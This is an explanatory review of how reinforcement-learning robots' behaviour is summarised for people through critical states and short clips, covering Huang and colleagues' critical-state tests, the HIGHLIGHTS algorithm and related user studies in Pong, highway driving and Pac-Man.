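# Trajectory-based explanations of robot behaviour: showing critical states in their task context

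## Why people are shown selected moments of a robot's behaviour

A trajectory-based explanation is a short stretch of a robot's behaviour, usually a video clip, that researchers select to show people how the robot acts. The clip typically centres on a critical state, a moment when the choice of action greatly affects the outcome, and includes some of what came before and after. Other methods show only the critical state, as a still image with the robot's action marked on it. Both approaches belong to explainable reinforcement learning, a branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of learned controllers understandable to people. They are meant to help people decide whether to use a robot, which of two robots to choose, or when to take over the controls.

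Many robots are now controlled by a neural network that learns from demonstrations or from trial and error and turns camera images directly into movements, so engineers have no program to read. Nor can anyone check what the robot would do in every possible situation, as Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) point out in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. Their proposal to show people selected moments is based on the observation that for many tasks most situations hardly matter. A self-driving car alone on a highway can change speed a little or drift slightly to one side without affecting how the journey ends. But when the vehicle in front slams on its brakes, the car has to brake at once. People learn far more from seeing what the car does in the second situation than in the first.

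### States, actions and Q-values

Most of this research describes the robot's task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the robot is in a state $s$, which consists of what its controller receives about the situation, such as camera images, joint angles and the grip of the hand. After the robot takes an action $a$, it receives a reward $r$, a number that scores the step, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that picks the action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes deterministic policies, which assign one action to each state, from stochastic policies, which assign a probability to each action in each state. A trajectory is a sequence of consecutive states and the actions taken in them, and a rollout is the trajectory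 produced by running a policy, usually in simulation.

The steps can be very short. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained two-armed robots to drive screws, fasten zip ties and plug in cables. The robots run at 50 control steps a second, so a task of 30 to 120 seconds takes roughly 1,500 to 6,000 steps. The reward is sparse. A human supervisor marks the end of each attempt as a success (1) or a failure (0), and every earlier step gets no reward.

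With a reward like that, the immediate score of a step halfway through the task is always zero and carries no information about whether the step was a good one. The Q-value fills the gap. It is the total future reward to expect if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ now and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \;\middle|\; s_t=s,\ a_t=a\,\right]$$

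The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula allows any action at the current step and assumes the robot follows its policy afterwards, so comparing Q-values across actions isolates the value of this one choice. In practice the exact values are unknown, so the robot's software estimates them from experience, often with a second neural network trained alongside the policy, and the estimates can be wrong.

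### A chair leg, carried and then inserted

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) uses chair assembly as an example throughout. To take invented numbers, suppose a robot arm earns 10 points for properly fitting a leg to a chair and nothing for anything else, and the discount is small enough to ignore. A Q-value of 9.0 then means a 90 per cent chance that the leg ends up in place.

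| State | Best action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the leg to the chair | Take the direct path: 9.0 | Take a higher path: 8.8 | Take a wide detour: 8.7 |
| Inserting the leg | Push it in straight: 9.0 | Push it in at a tilt: 2.0 | Open the gripper early: 1.0 |

Only the insertion is critical. While the arm carries the leg, the worst of the three actions is valued 0.3 points below the best. A detour wastes a little time and perhaps adds a little risk, but the policy takes over again on the next step and still brings the leg to the chair. At the insertion, the second-best action is valued 7 points below the best, and the worst 8 points below. A tilted push jams the leg and an open gripper drops it. The policy seldom recovers from either, but the values are above zero because it sometimes does.

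Criticality depends on how much the actions in a state differ in value, not on how well the task is going, since the best action is worth 9.0 in both states. Researchers use different formulas to turn this spread into a single number, the state importance, but the insertion scores far higher than the carrying on any sensible formula.

Q-values are the robot's own estimates, so a robot that has learned the task badly may also mark the wrong moments as critical. If training had produced estimates of 9.0, 8.9 and 8.8 for the same three actions at the insertion, no method that relies on Q-values would select that moment, although an early release would still drop the leg. Huang and colleagues regard such an omission as useful evidence. In their example, a car's critical states include a pedestrian on a marked crossing but not a pedestrian crossing elsewhere. A passenger who notices this knows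 to be ready to take over when someone crosses away from a marked crossing, but to notice it, the passenger must already have a good idea of which states should be included.

Real robots show the same broad pattern as the invented numbers. In the tasks that Xu and colleagues studied, the original policy already managed grasping and transport reasonably well. It most often slowed down or failed during the demanding part, the insertion, fastening or rotation, which lasts 5 to 20 seconds, or 250 to 1,000 control steps. (The researchers identified this "critical phase" by looking at where precision mattered, not by computing it from Q-values.) So on a physical arm, a critical state usually sits in a run of nearly identical ones, and a selection method has to avoid filling its whole summary with them.

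### Explaining one decision and summarising a policy

Someone watching the arm might ask why it pushed at that moment, or what it generally does with chair legs. Researchers call an answer to the first question a local explanation and an answer to the second a global one. In a medical example from *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019), a local explanation of a treatment policy would give the reasons for prescribing one drug to one patient, while a global summary would show a range of patients and the treatment the policy assigns to each. People usually want a local explanation after a decision has been made and a global summary beforehand, when they are still deciding whether to rely on the system.

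Selected moments serve the global purpose by forming a policy summary, a small set of states or trajectories chosen to show how the robot behaves in general. The summary is meant to help viewers build a mental model, a working idea of what the robot can do and how it will act. In his review of more than 250 papers, Saulières counts 13 works that summarise a policy with sequences of behaviour and 8 that do so with critical states. Both groups are small compared with the 88 works that try to make the policy itself readable, for instance as a decision tree.

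The word "saliency" causes confusion here because it names a technique on each side of the divide. In most machine-learning papers, a saliency map is a heat map over a single input. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) makes one for a program that plays video games by blurring a small patch of the screen, measuring how much the program's output changes, and repeating this across the image. In Pong, blurring the ball gives the program less precise information about where the ball is. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) lists four families of such maps, which differ in how they measure each region's influence, and identifies 46 claims about agents' behaviour, from 11 papers, that are based on them. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to robots, covering the target object in the camera image with a flat colour and measuring how far the network's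 internal representation of the action shifts.

Habibian and colleagues use "saliency methods" to mean methods that pick out important states and show the robot's actions there, which differs from the usual sense. For the chair leg, a saliency map in the usual sense would take a given camera frame of the insertion and colour the regions that influenced the push, probably the hole and the tip of the leg. A saliency method in the review's sense would pick that frame out of the thousands in the rollout as worth looking at, without showing which pixels mattered.

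Heat maps are also limited when the task unfolds over time. A map that highlights the hole does not show that the arm went on to fit the leg. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that such methods can reveal which features influenced an action, but not how the action contributes to the long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle what follows.

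Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, argue that much of a robot's behaviour is dull to watch, as when a self-driving car sits in traffic for an hour, and that people who face a long recording may give up or stop paying attention just before the part that matters. Performance statistics are quicker to take in, but they also leave out those parts. Huang and colleagues imagine a passenger who learns that a car has driven more than a million miles without an accident but still does not know which situations it cannot handle. Amir and Amir compare their approach to the highlight videos that sports scouts prepare of a player's games, except that a robot's summary should include its failures.

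### What a still of the insertion leaves out

In their review, Habibian and colleagues write that people who see only disconnected states, with the action taken in each, can find it hard to picture the robot's behaviour as a whole. Some methods therefore show trajectories that pass through critical states, so that people see each decision within the larger task. The review's two examples are the work of Amir and Amir and *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) by Du and colleagues. Du and colleagues also argue that explanations of single actions can be informative in critical states but still fail to convey an overall strategy.

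For example, a still might show the gripper holding the chair leg, with the tip of the leg touching the hole and an arrow marking a downward push.

The picture does not show whether the arm carried the leg there in one smooth movement or is on its fourth try. Xu and colleagues saw this difference when their robots plugged in an Ethernet cable. The original policy often approached the port, backed off, readjusted and tried again, sometimes several times, whereas after further training the robot approached and inserted the plug in one fluid motion. A still of the plug at the mouth of the port could come from either policy. The robot's earlier movements also affect what happens next. Success rates were lower when the robots had to perform the whole task than when each trial began just before the insertion, which Xu and colleagues attribute to compounding errors from the earlier grasping and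 lifting.

The still also doesn't show clearly what the robot was attempting. In *FurnitureVLA*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a pair of robot arms assemble a full-size IKEA chair, with magnets in place of screws, and saw the arms make small corrective movements to line up the magnets before an insertion. They also saw a gripper with a poor hold on the seat panel open, shift and grasp again. In a still taken halfway through, the correction could look like a clumsy insertion, and the deliberate regrasp could look like a drop. The arrow helps only a little, because it shows the direction of the next small movement but not its purpose.

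It is also hard to tell from one photograph whether the push succeeded. On the IKEA chair, a part that was 1 cm out of place could still snap in, while at 1.5 cm the parts fell apart, and half a centimetre is hard to judge from a photograph. A finding from the same project suggests how hard this judgement is. Ma and colleagues tried a version of their policy that marked progress in fixed jumps from one assembly step to the next. In simulation it never completed a piece of furniture because it got stuck after finishing a step, which the researchers attribute to the close resemblance between a nearly assembled part and an assembled one. This is evidence about a neural network's vision, not people's, but a person with one frame has little more to go on. Nor can a viewer safely assume that the push succeeded, since the real robots completed the whole chair in 40 per cent of 15 attempts. Another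 second or two of video would usually show the result, because the leg either stays in or falls out.

The case for context is plausible, but so far it is an argument rather than a finding. Habibian and colleagues cite no experiment for their statement that disconnected states are hard to put together. Amir and Amir chose trajectories over single states for the same reason, and support the choice with the example that watching a self-driving car for one second reveals little of use. If clips do help, it might be because people see more of the robot, since at 50 steps a second a ten-second clip contains 500 states and a still contains one. To test whether context itself helps, an experimenter would have to show everyone the same critical states, include the surrounding behaviour for only some people, and keep the total viewing time equal.

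Viewing time also limits how much of a robot's policy a summary can cover. Habibian and colleagues describe a trade-off in the number of critical states. Showing as many as possible may overload the viewer, while showing only a few may not capture the policy. Adding context to each state makes this trade-off harder. Amir and Amir define a summary as $k$ trajectories of $l$ consecutive states each, so the viewer watches roughly $k \times l$ states, and increasing $l$ means reducing $k$ unless the viewer is willing to watch for longer. One minute is enough for twelve five-second clips or three twenty-second clips. The longer clips would show the arm picking up a leg, carrying it across and pushing it into place, but if all three happened to show legs, the viewer might approve a robot that fits legs perfectly and fumbles the seat.

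## Critical states shown one at a time

Huang and colleagues showed people a handful of critical states without the context that connects them, then tested whether viewers could tell a better policy from a worse one and whether they knew when to take over. Viewers did rather well, so these results are the natural benchmark for any method that adds context.

### Why separate states might be enough

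*Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019), a doctoral dissertation that includes the same experiments, gives a theoretical argument for showing states separately. It models the viewer as someone who sees pairs of states and actions and works out which policy would produce them. The pairs need not come from a single trajectory, because a policy picks each action from the current state alone. How the gripper reached the hole does not affect what the policy does there, unless the current state reflects some of that history.

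A large neural network is so flexible that each state-action pair reveals only what the policy does in that one state, so a complete description would need a pair for every state, which is too many to show. Huang's solution is to show only the critical states. Viewers learn that the choice of action matters only in these states and similar ones, so they can infer that the robot has no strong preference anywhere else.

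In one example, a robot in a small grid world can move only up or right and cannot cross grey squares. One goal is worth 10 points and another is worth 1. On most squares the choice between up and right matters little, but on one square moving right is a "point of no return", after which the robot can reach only the 1-point goal. That square is the policy's only critical state, and a viewer who sees the robot move up there knows the most important thing about the policy.

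This argument is about what an ideal reasoner could work out, whereas the previous section was about real viewers, who struggle to interpret a still. But video has a weakness too. Huang mentions elsewhere in the dissertation that people watching a robot see its states but have to guess its actions. If an arm grips an object on a table and stops moving, it may be pausing or pulling too weakly to lift the object. A still with the action marked on it would show which, but a clip might not.

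### Two tests for a critical state

Huang and colleagues offer two definitions. One uses the policy's action probabilities and the other uses its Q-values.

The probability test is based on entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s))=-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln \pi(a|s)$$

Entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. A state is critical if its entropy is below a threshold $t$:

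$$C_\pi=\{\,s \mid \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s))<t\,\}$$

Suppose the chair-assembly robot picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, the rule Huang uses in the grid world. While carrying the leg, it takes the direct path 39 per cent of the time, the higher path 32 per cent and the wide detour 29 per cent. The entropy is 1.09, just under the maximum of 1.10 for three actions. At the insertion, it pushes the leg in straight 99.9 per cent of the time, and the entropy is about 0.01.

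The Q-value test subtracts the mean Q-value of all available actions from the best one:

$$C_\pi=\{\,s \mid Q_{\text{best}}(s)-Q_{\text{mean}}(s)>t\,\}$$

The mean gives every action equal weight, so it is the value the robot can expect if it picks its next action at random. The score is therefore the expected loss from one random choice. While the arm carries the leg, the mean is 8.83 and the score is about 0.17. At the insertion, the mean is 4.0 and the score is 5.0. Any threshold between these two scores selects only the insertion.

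The mean makes the score depend on which actions are on the list. If the arm had a second way of pushing the leg in straight, also worth 9.0, the insertion would score only 3.75, although a tilted push would be just as harmful as before. (Amir and Amir subtract the lowest Q-value instead of the mean, a formula that *From Actions to Words* (2025) restates.)

### Why the training method matters

The entropy test fails for many ordinary policies. A robot trained only to maximise reward gains nothing by varying its behaviour, so it may take the direct path every time, even for an advantage of only 0.2 points. The policy's entropy is then close to zero everywhere, so every state counts as critical.

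Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the policy for acting as randomly as it can afford to. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth relative to the task reward. Random choices cost almost nothing while the arm carries the leg, so the policy varies its path and collects the bonus. At the insertion a random choice would cost far more than the bonus pays. The same training supports the inference that viewers are supposed to make about the states they don't see, since a policy that maximises reward alone may act in a very fixed way in states that hardly matter.

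Even so, low entropy is a sign of a firm preference, which does not mean the stakes are high. *CARL* (2025), which describes a training method for AI agents, instead treats high entropy as a sign of criticality. Its highly critical states have clearly higher entropy than the others, because an unsure agent gives similar probabilities to several actions. A half-trained robot might not yet have learned which push works at the insertion. It would then spread its choices evenly, and the entropy test would miss the most important moment of the task.

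The entropy bonus can also lead a policy to favour the wrong actions. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) constructs a task in which only one range of actions at a critical state leads towards the reward. Soft Actor-Critic, the maximum-entropy algorithm that Huang and colleagues used, learned the wrong range because the bonus available in later states made that route look more valuable. PPO, a standard algorithm, learned the right one. For someone inspecting a robot, this kind of error is less worrying than an omission, provided the summary includes the state, because they can see the wrong action.

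In practice, Huang and colleagues found the Q-value test more reliable. They observed that a policy can raise its entropy by exploiting simulator quirks such as action clipping. For example, if the simulator treats every steering command beyond the limit as a full turn, a policy can spread its probability over many such commands and have high entropy, even though they all turn the wheel fully.

### From 10,000 timesteps to ten states

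In their driving experiment, Huang and colleagues ran each policy for 10,000 timesteps and kept the 1,000 most critical states. To avoid filling the summary with near-identical moments, they sorted these states into ten groups with k-means++, a standard clustering algorithm that puts each item with the nearest of a fixed number of centres. They then showed the most critical state from each group.

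The algorithm compared states by the output of the policy network's last hidden layer, the list of numbers the network computes just before it chooses an action. Two traffic scenes that look different on screen can therefore end up in the same group if the network processes them similarly. According to Huang's dissertation, this choice assumes that people generalise from one state to similar ones as the network does, but neither experiment tested that assumption.

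Keeping a fixed share of states also changes the meaning of "critical". The procedure always returns ten states, even for a policy with only three kinds of situation where the action matters much. The other seven would be critical only compared with an uneventful drive, and a viewer could easily take them for mistakes.

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also selects single states to show people, but it identifies these "strategic states" from the trajectories that lead to them under the policy rather than from how much the choice of action matters.

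### What the viewer is supposed to conclude

Huang and colleagues assume that viewers know the task well enough to compare the states shown with the ones they would expect. Viewers may then find three kinds of fault.

- A false positive is a state on display that the viewer considers unimportant. One of the paper's examples is a car that treats it as critical to slow down when the vehicle in front is still far away.
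- A false negative is a state that the viewer considers critical and the robot's estimates do not, such as a red light.
- In the case of a wrong action, the robot's estimates correctly mark the state as critical, but the robot does the wrong thing in it.

Any of these may be a reason not to use the robot. If the viewer finds nothing obviously wrong and puts the robot to work under supervision, what they have seen should also tell them when to intervene:

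| Critical in the viewer's judgement | Critical by the robot's estimates | What the viewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Leave the robot alone |
| Yes | Yes | Leave the robot alone, having already approved what it does in such states |
| Yes | No | Take control immediately |

A supervisor needs a summary to tell the last two rows apart, and without one may intervene in both. The supervisor also has to remember what the summary left out, which is hard. Ten states represent a thousand, so a pedestrian who appears in none of them may still belong to a group that one of them represents. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the mental burden and suggest showing additional states, critical or not, to correct the wrong conclusions people are likely to draw.

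They also leave open what to do about a policy that performs very well in training but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect people shouldn't trust it, because it will probably fail in unfamiliar situations. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, warn more generally that even the best examples of an agent's behaviour in training may reveal little about how it will act in changed conditions.

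### Pong: people notice wrong actions more than omissions

Huang and colleagues tested how people respond to each kind of fault using the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. They recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into six groups. Five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had assembled by hand. One set was correct, and the other four each contained one fault: a false negative, a weak false positive, a clear false positive or a wrong action. The sixth group saw no states and read only that the policy wins in 95 per cent of cases.

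Before this, everyone looked at six game positions and judged whether the choice of action was critical in each. They agreed that it was critical in only two, both with the ball almost at the paddle. Afterwards they looked at the six positions again and decided whether they would take control.

People who saw the wrong action gave the robot significantly worse ratings on all three questions (whether they trusted it, would deploy it and thought it needed their help) than people who saw the correct set (p < 0.0001). They also took control more often in one of the two critical positions (p = 0.05) and in another position that was only weakly critical (p < 0.01).

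False positives and false negatives did not significantly lower the ratings. People who saw them tended to take control more often in the critical positions, but with p = 0.11 that could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. The result is still a concern for the method, because viewers have to notice what is missing to know when to take over. With about a dozen people in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

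Almost half of the people who saw the correct set still chose to take control at the two critical positions, even though the set showed the policy acting properly in similar states. By the logic of the table above, they should have left the robot alone. Overall, people who saw the correct set still tended to intervene less than those who had read only the 95 per cent figure.

The experiment can't confirm that the lack of context caused this result. Someone who sees the paddle moving towards the ball but never sees the ball come back might well stay cautious, but people may also prefer to act when the stakes are high, and taking over an imaginary game of Pong has no consequences for them.

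### Driving: ten states against a minute of footage

The main experiment used policies trained to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway seen from above. The car could not brake, so some crashes were unavoidable. Huang and colleagues trained one policy for 10,000 iterations and another for 3,000. The better policy crashed once every 700 timesteps on average, and the worse one once every 640. Those rates alone would give a passenger little reason to prefer either policy. But the worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one handled, and its ten critical states included two apparent false positives.

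Sixty people were each assigned to see either the ten critical states of each policy, its actions in randomly chosen states, or a continuous one-minute rollout. For each policy, they gave a rating and then said, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to take control in nine traffic situations, seven of them critical. Trust counted as appropriate if people trusted the better policy more.

The main result was that people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other two groups showed a significant difference. The viewing method also significantly affected the gap between the two policies (p = 0.005).

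The ratings were less conclusive. People who had seen critical states favoured the better policy on all five questions, but the difference was significant only for agreement with the policy about which states were crucial (p = 0.01). The differences in trust, willingness to deploy, perceived need for help and belief that the robot could handle every crucial scenario were not significant. The rollout group also tended to favour the better policy, though less consistently, and people who saw random states rated the two policies about equally.

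The main tests pool the answers for all seven critical situations, so they show that people told the policies apart, but not that they intervened in the particular situations where the worse policy fails. People who had seen critical states were also less inclined overall to take over from either policy, which is not obviously an improvement when a policy has known failures. The test of the gap allows for some people being more inclined to intervene than others, but otherwise treats each person's 14 answers as independent. If people also differ in how strongly they distinguish between the policies, the reported p-value is too small.

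### Selection and continuity changed together

The driving result challenges the idea that context is what helps. People were better able to decide which policy needed watching after seeing ten disconnected states than after seeing the rollout, even though the rollout showed every moment in context and contained far more footage.

The rollout, however, was an ordinary minute of driving that nobody had selected for its important moments. Sorting the three conditions by selection and continuity shows which combination is missing:

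| | Separate states | Continuous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selected as critical | Significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy | Not tested |
| Not selected | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The left-hand column is the fairest comparison, because both groups saw separate states and only the selection differed, and its results support selection. The bottom row compares separate states with continuous behaviour when neither is selected. Ratings there slightly favour the rollout, but the difference is too small to support a conclusion. Trajectory-based explanations would fill the top right-hand cell, which is for continuous clips around critical states. The driving study gives no reason to expect such clips to do better or worse than single states.

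Huang and colleagues write that they showed the policy's behaviour in each critical state, but they do not specify whether people saw a still image or a very short animation. An animation would have given viewers a little context.

No published experiment seems to have shown the same critical states to one group as stills and to another as clips. The closest is probably *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019), which compared single states with short runs of consecutive states, keeping the total number of states equal. It did not select states for being critical, and it used simulated agents instead of robots.

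In one of the study's two tasks, an agent chose drug treatments for simulated HIV patients, whose condition appeared as a bar chart. People saw either 12 separate states or four runs of three consecutive states. In the other task, an agent moved across a grid of coloured tiles, and people saw either 24 separate states or six runs of four. Everyone then predicted the agent's action in nine new states.

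| Task | Single states | Short runs | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% |

Single states did significantly better than runs in the HIV task (p < 0.001), and there was no significant difference on the grid. Neither result favours context, but they are only weak evidence against it, because the two kinds of summary differed in the states they showed as well as in format. One algorithm picked single states that would help someone who predicts by analogy with similar cases, while another picked runs that would help someone who first infers the agent's goal.

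The choice of test questions made the comparison more lopsided. Lage and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which a summary would work well for one style of reasoning and badly for the other. In the HIV task, a computer model that reasoned by analogy answered 67 per cent of the nine questions correctly from the single states and 33 per cent from the runs. Over all the states outside the summaries, it scored 89 per cent from the single states and 76 per cent from the runs. Most participants in that task (78 per cent) also described reasoning by analogy, so the questions favoured single states, the format that suited their reasoning.

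On the grid, people's predictions depended more on how they reasoned than on what they saw. Those who described working out the agent's goal predicted 66 per cent of its actions correctly, compared with 27 per cent for those who described matching similar tiles. Among those who worked out the goal, accuracy did not differ between people shown single states and people shown runs. Runs may have been less necessary on the grid, though, because both of these groups could see all of it, including the tiles around each state and where each move would lead. A camera image of a gripper at the mouth of a hole gives viewers much less information.

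## HIGHLIGHTS: short clips around the most important states

Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, uses the agent's Q-values to pick out important moments, much as Huang and colleagues did. An action may mean little on its own, so HIGHLIGHTS extracts a short clip around each moment. Amir and Amir then asked people to choose between Pac-Man agents based on these clips.

### The gap between the best and the worst action

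HIGHLIGHTS scores a state by subtracting the lowest Q-value from the highest:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The score is the future reward the agent would lose by taking the worst available action once. For the chair-assembly arm, the score is 0.3 while the arm carries the leg and 8.0 at the insertion. A second good way of pushing the leg in lowered the insertion's score under Huang and colleagues' formula, but it would not change this score.

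The idea of focusing on the most important states is older than policy summaries. Saulières traces it to work by Clouse in 1996, and Amir and Amir took it from research in which one learning program teaches another. A teacher that can give only limited advice should give it in the states where a mistake would have the worst consequences for the student. A viewer's attention is also limited, so a summary shows these states.

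### Building the summary while the agent plays

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation and keeps a list of at most $k$ clips, each $l$ states long. At every step it does the following:

1. It adds the new state and action to a buffer that holds the latest $l$ states, dropping the oldest if the buffer is full.
2. It computes the state's importance.
3. If the list has room, it opens a clip for this state. If the list is full, it does so only when the state scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip, which it then deletes.
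4. After opening a clip, it lets the agent continue for a set number of steps and then copies the buffer into the clip, so that the clip includes what happened next.
5. It opens no other clip until a fixed gap has passed.

Amir and Amir drew five clips of 40 states each from 50 simulated games. Each clip showed 29 states before the important state and 10 after it. The gap of 50 ruled out the next 49 states as the important state of a new clip. Even if the algorithm selected the fiftieth, the new clip would start only 29 states before it, leaving at least 10 unseen states between the two clips.

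The following run uses $k=2$, four-state clips that include one state after the important state, and a gap of four. The scores are invented, and each step stands for a longer piece of the arm's work. The table omits only steps that fall within a gap.

| Step | What the arm does | Importance | What HIGHLIGHTS does | Clips in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries a leg | 0.3 | Opens clip A | A 0.3 |
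| 5 | Carries the leg | 0.4 | Opens clip B | A 0.3, B 0.4 |
| 9 | Lines the leg up with the hole | 3.0 | Opens clip C, deletes A | B 0.4, C 3.0 |
| 10 | Pushes the leg in | 8.0 | Skips the state because of the gap | B 0.4, C 3.0 |
| 13 | Moves back to the parts | 0.3 | Rejects the state, which scores below B | B 0.4, C 3.0 |
| 14 | Grips the seat panel | 5.0 | Opens clip D, deletes B | C 3.0, D 5.0 |
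| 18 | Lines up the next part | 4.0 | Opens clip E, deletes C | D 5.0, E 4.0 |

The two surviving clips cover steps 12 to 15 and 16 to 19. Neither includes the push at step 10, by far the most important state of the run. The push came one step after the alignment, which HIGHLIGHTS had already selected. Clip C included the push as the one state after the alignment, but the clip kept the alignment's score of 3.0 and was soon dropped.

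With the settings that Amir and Amir used, a clip can also end before the most important moment. Importance can rise gradually as a ghost approaches Pac-Man, and the algorithm selects the first state that scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip in its list, without waiting for the peak. If the peak comes 20 steps later, the clip misses it. This probably matters most early on. Once the list contains only high scores, a state has to be near a peak to get in, and similar situations are likely to recur over 50 games.

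Amir and Amir built the summary during play to save time and memory. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, recorded 10,000 steps first and then worked down the ranking from the top. In the run above, that procedure would have chosen step 10 before anything else. (Anyone who implements the original should also note that its pseudocode never empties the buffer between games. A clip around a state just before Pac-Man's death could run on into the opening of the next game.)

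The context window covers 29 states before the important state and 10 after, so the clip shows about three times as much lead-up as consequences. Amir and Amir do not explain this split or compare it with others, and Huber and colleagues used 10 states on each side. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They note that with too few steps after the action, the difference does not have time to appear, and with too many, later decisions start to influence what the viewer sees.

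Whatever the best split between lead-up and aftermath, the state counts cannot simply be copied to a physical robot. Xu and colleagues' robot arms run at 50 control steps a second, so a clip of 40 states would last 0.8 seconds and end 0.2 seconds after the critical state. Showing three seconds before the critical state and two seconds after it would take about 250 states.

### HIGHLIGHTS-DIV: replacing the most similar clip

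If the highest-scoring states all resemble one another, HIGHLIGHTS may fill the summary with similar clips. Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, finds the state in the summary that is most similar to the new one, for example by the distance between their lists of features. It compares the new state's importance only with that state's, and if the new state scores higher, its clip replaces the other.

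Suppose the summary contains the insertion of one leg, with an importance score of 8.0, and the gripping of the seat panel, with a score of 5.0. The arm then inserts a second leg, which scores 7.5. The basic algorithm would replace the grip with this new insertion, so the viewer would see two insertions. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new insertion with the old one and leaves the summary unchanged because the new one scores lower. A later grip on the seat panel with a score of 5.5 would replace the earlier grip.

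The rule has a flaw, because the algorithm makes this comparison even when nothing in the summary is much like the new state. For example, the arm might tighten a bolt for the first time, in a state that scores 7.0. If the features of that state are slightly closer to the insertion than to the seat panel, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV rejects it. The viewer then never sees the bolt being tightened, although that state is new and more important than the seat panel.

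Huber and colleagues avoided this by using a threshold. Their version goes through the states from most to least important and skips one only if it is too close to a state already in the summary, including those shown as context. They set the threshold at the 3rd percentile of the distances between all pairs in a random sample of 1,000 states. They measured distance by comparing raw screen images, which is a crude measure of similarity, but they found no obvious duplicates when they looked through a sample.

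### Two experiments with Pac-Man

In the game that Amir and Amir used, Ms. Pac-Man moves through a maze and earns 10 points for each small pellet she eats. Ghosts chase her, but eating a large power pellet earns 50 points and lets her eat the ghosts for a short time, for 200 points each. States tend to be important when a ghost is very close, or when she has a chance to eat a ghost or a power pellet.

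Amir and Amir trained three agents for different lengths of time so that they knew how the agents ranked. The agent trained for 200 games scored 2,262 points on average, the one trained for 400 scored 2,732, and the one trained for 2,000 scored 3,826. The first two were therefore the hardest pair to tell apart, and the first and third the easiest.

Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk watched summaries of two agents side by side and chose the one they would like to play on their behalf. The clips did not show the score. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Each person compared all three pairs of agents under each of three summary methods, making nine choices in all, and rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 7.

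The first experiment, with 40 participants, compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler methods. One showed the first clips from the agent's play, as if the viewer had watched until time ran out, and the other showed clips from random points. The second experiment, with 48 participants, replaced the clips from the start of play with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

| Comparison | Experiment | Odds ratio for choosing the better agent |
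|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first-seen clips | First | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | First | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | Second | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | Second | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, hardest pair only | Second | 4.2 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of a correct choice under two methods. If, hypothetically, people chose correctly 70 per cent of the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean they chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time with the other method. Amir and Amir classify ratios from 1.5 to 3 as small effects, 3 to 5 as medium and above 5 as large.

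All five differences are statistically significant, but the paper misprints the p-value for the 2.38. It gives p = 0.001 for a chi-square of 6.93, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008. A few paragraphs later, it correctly pairs a chi-square of 6.96 with p = 0.008. The result is still significant, but the evidence is weaker than the printed p-value implies.

In the first experiment, the advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair of agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the hardest pair was difficult with any summary and that the easiest pair was obvious even from random clips. In the second experiment, the advantage held across the pairs, and it was significant for each pair when they combined the data from both experiments.

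The ratio of 12.09 is high in large part because the first-seen clips were so bad. They were especially misleading for the easiest pair, where the better agent has by far the higher average score. Amir and Amir think the best agent took more risks at the start of a game. One participant predicted that its "risky turns" would end its game before the weaker agent's. The opening clips also didn't show what this agent did well, which was escaping the ghosts until it reached a power pellet and could eat them. Most people would probably watch a new machine's first few minutes by default, so the result is a useful warning, but random clips are the tougher comparison for HIGHLIGHTS.

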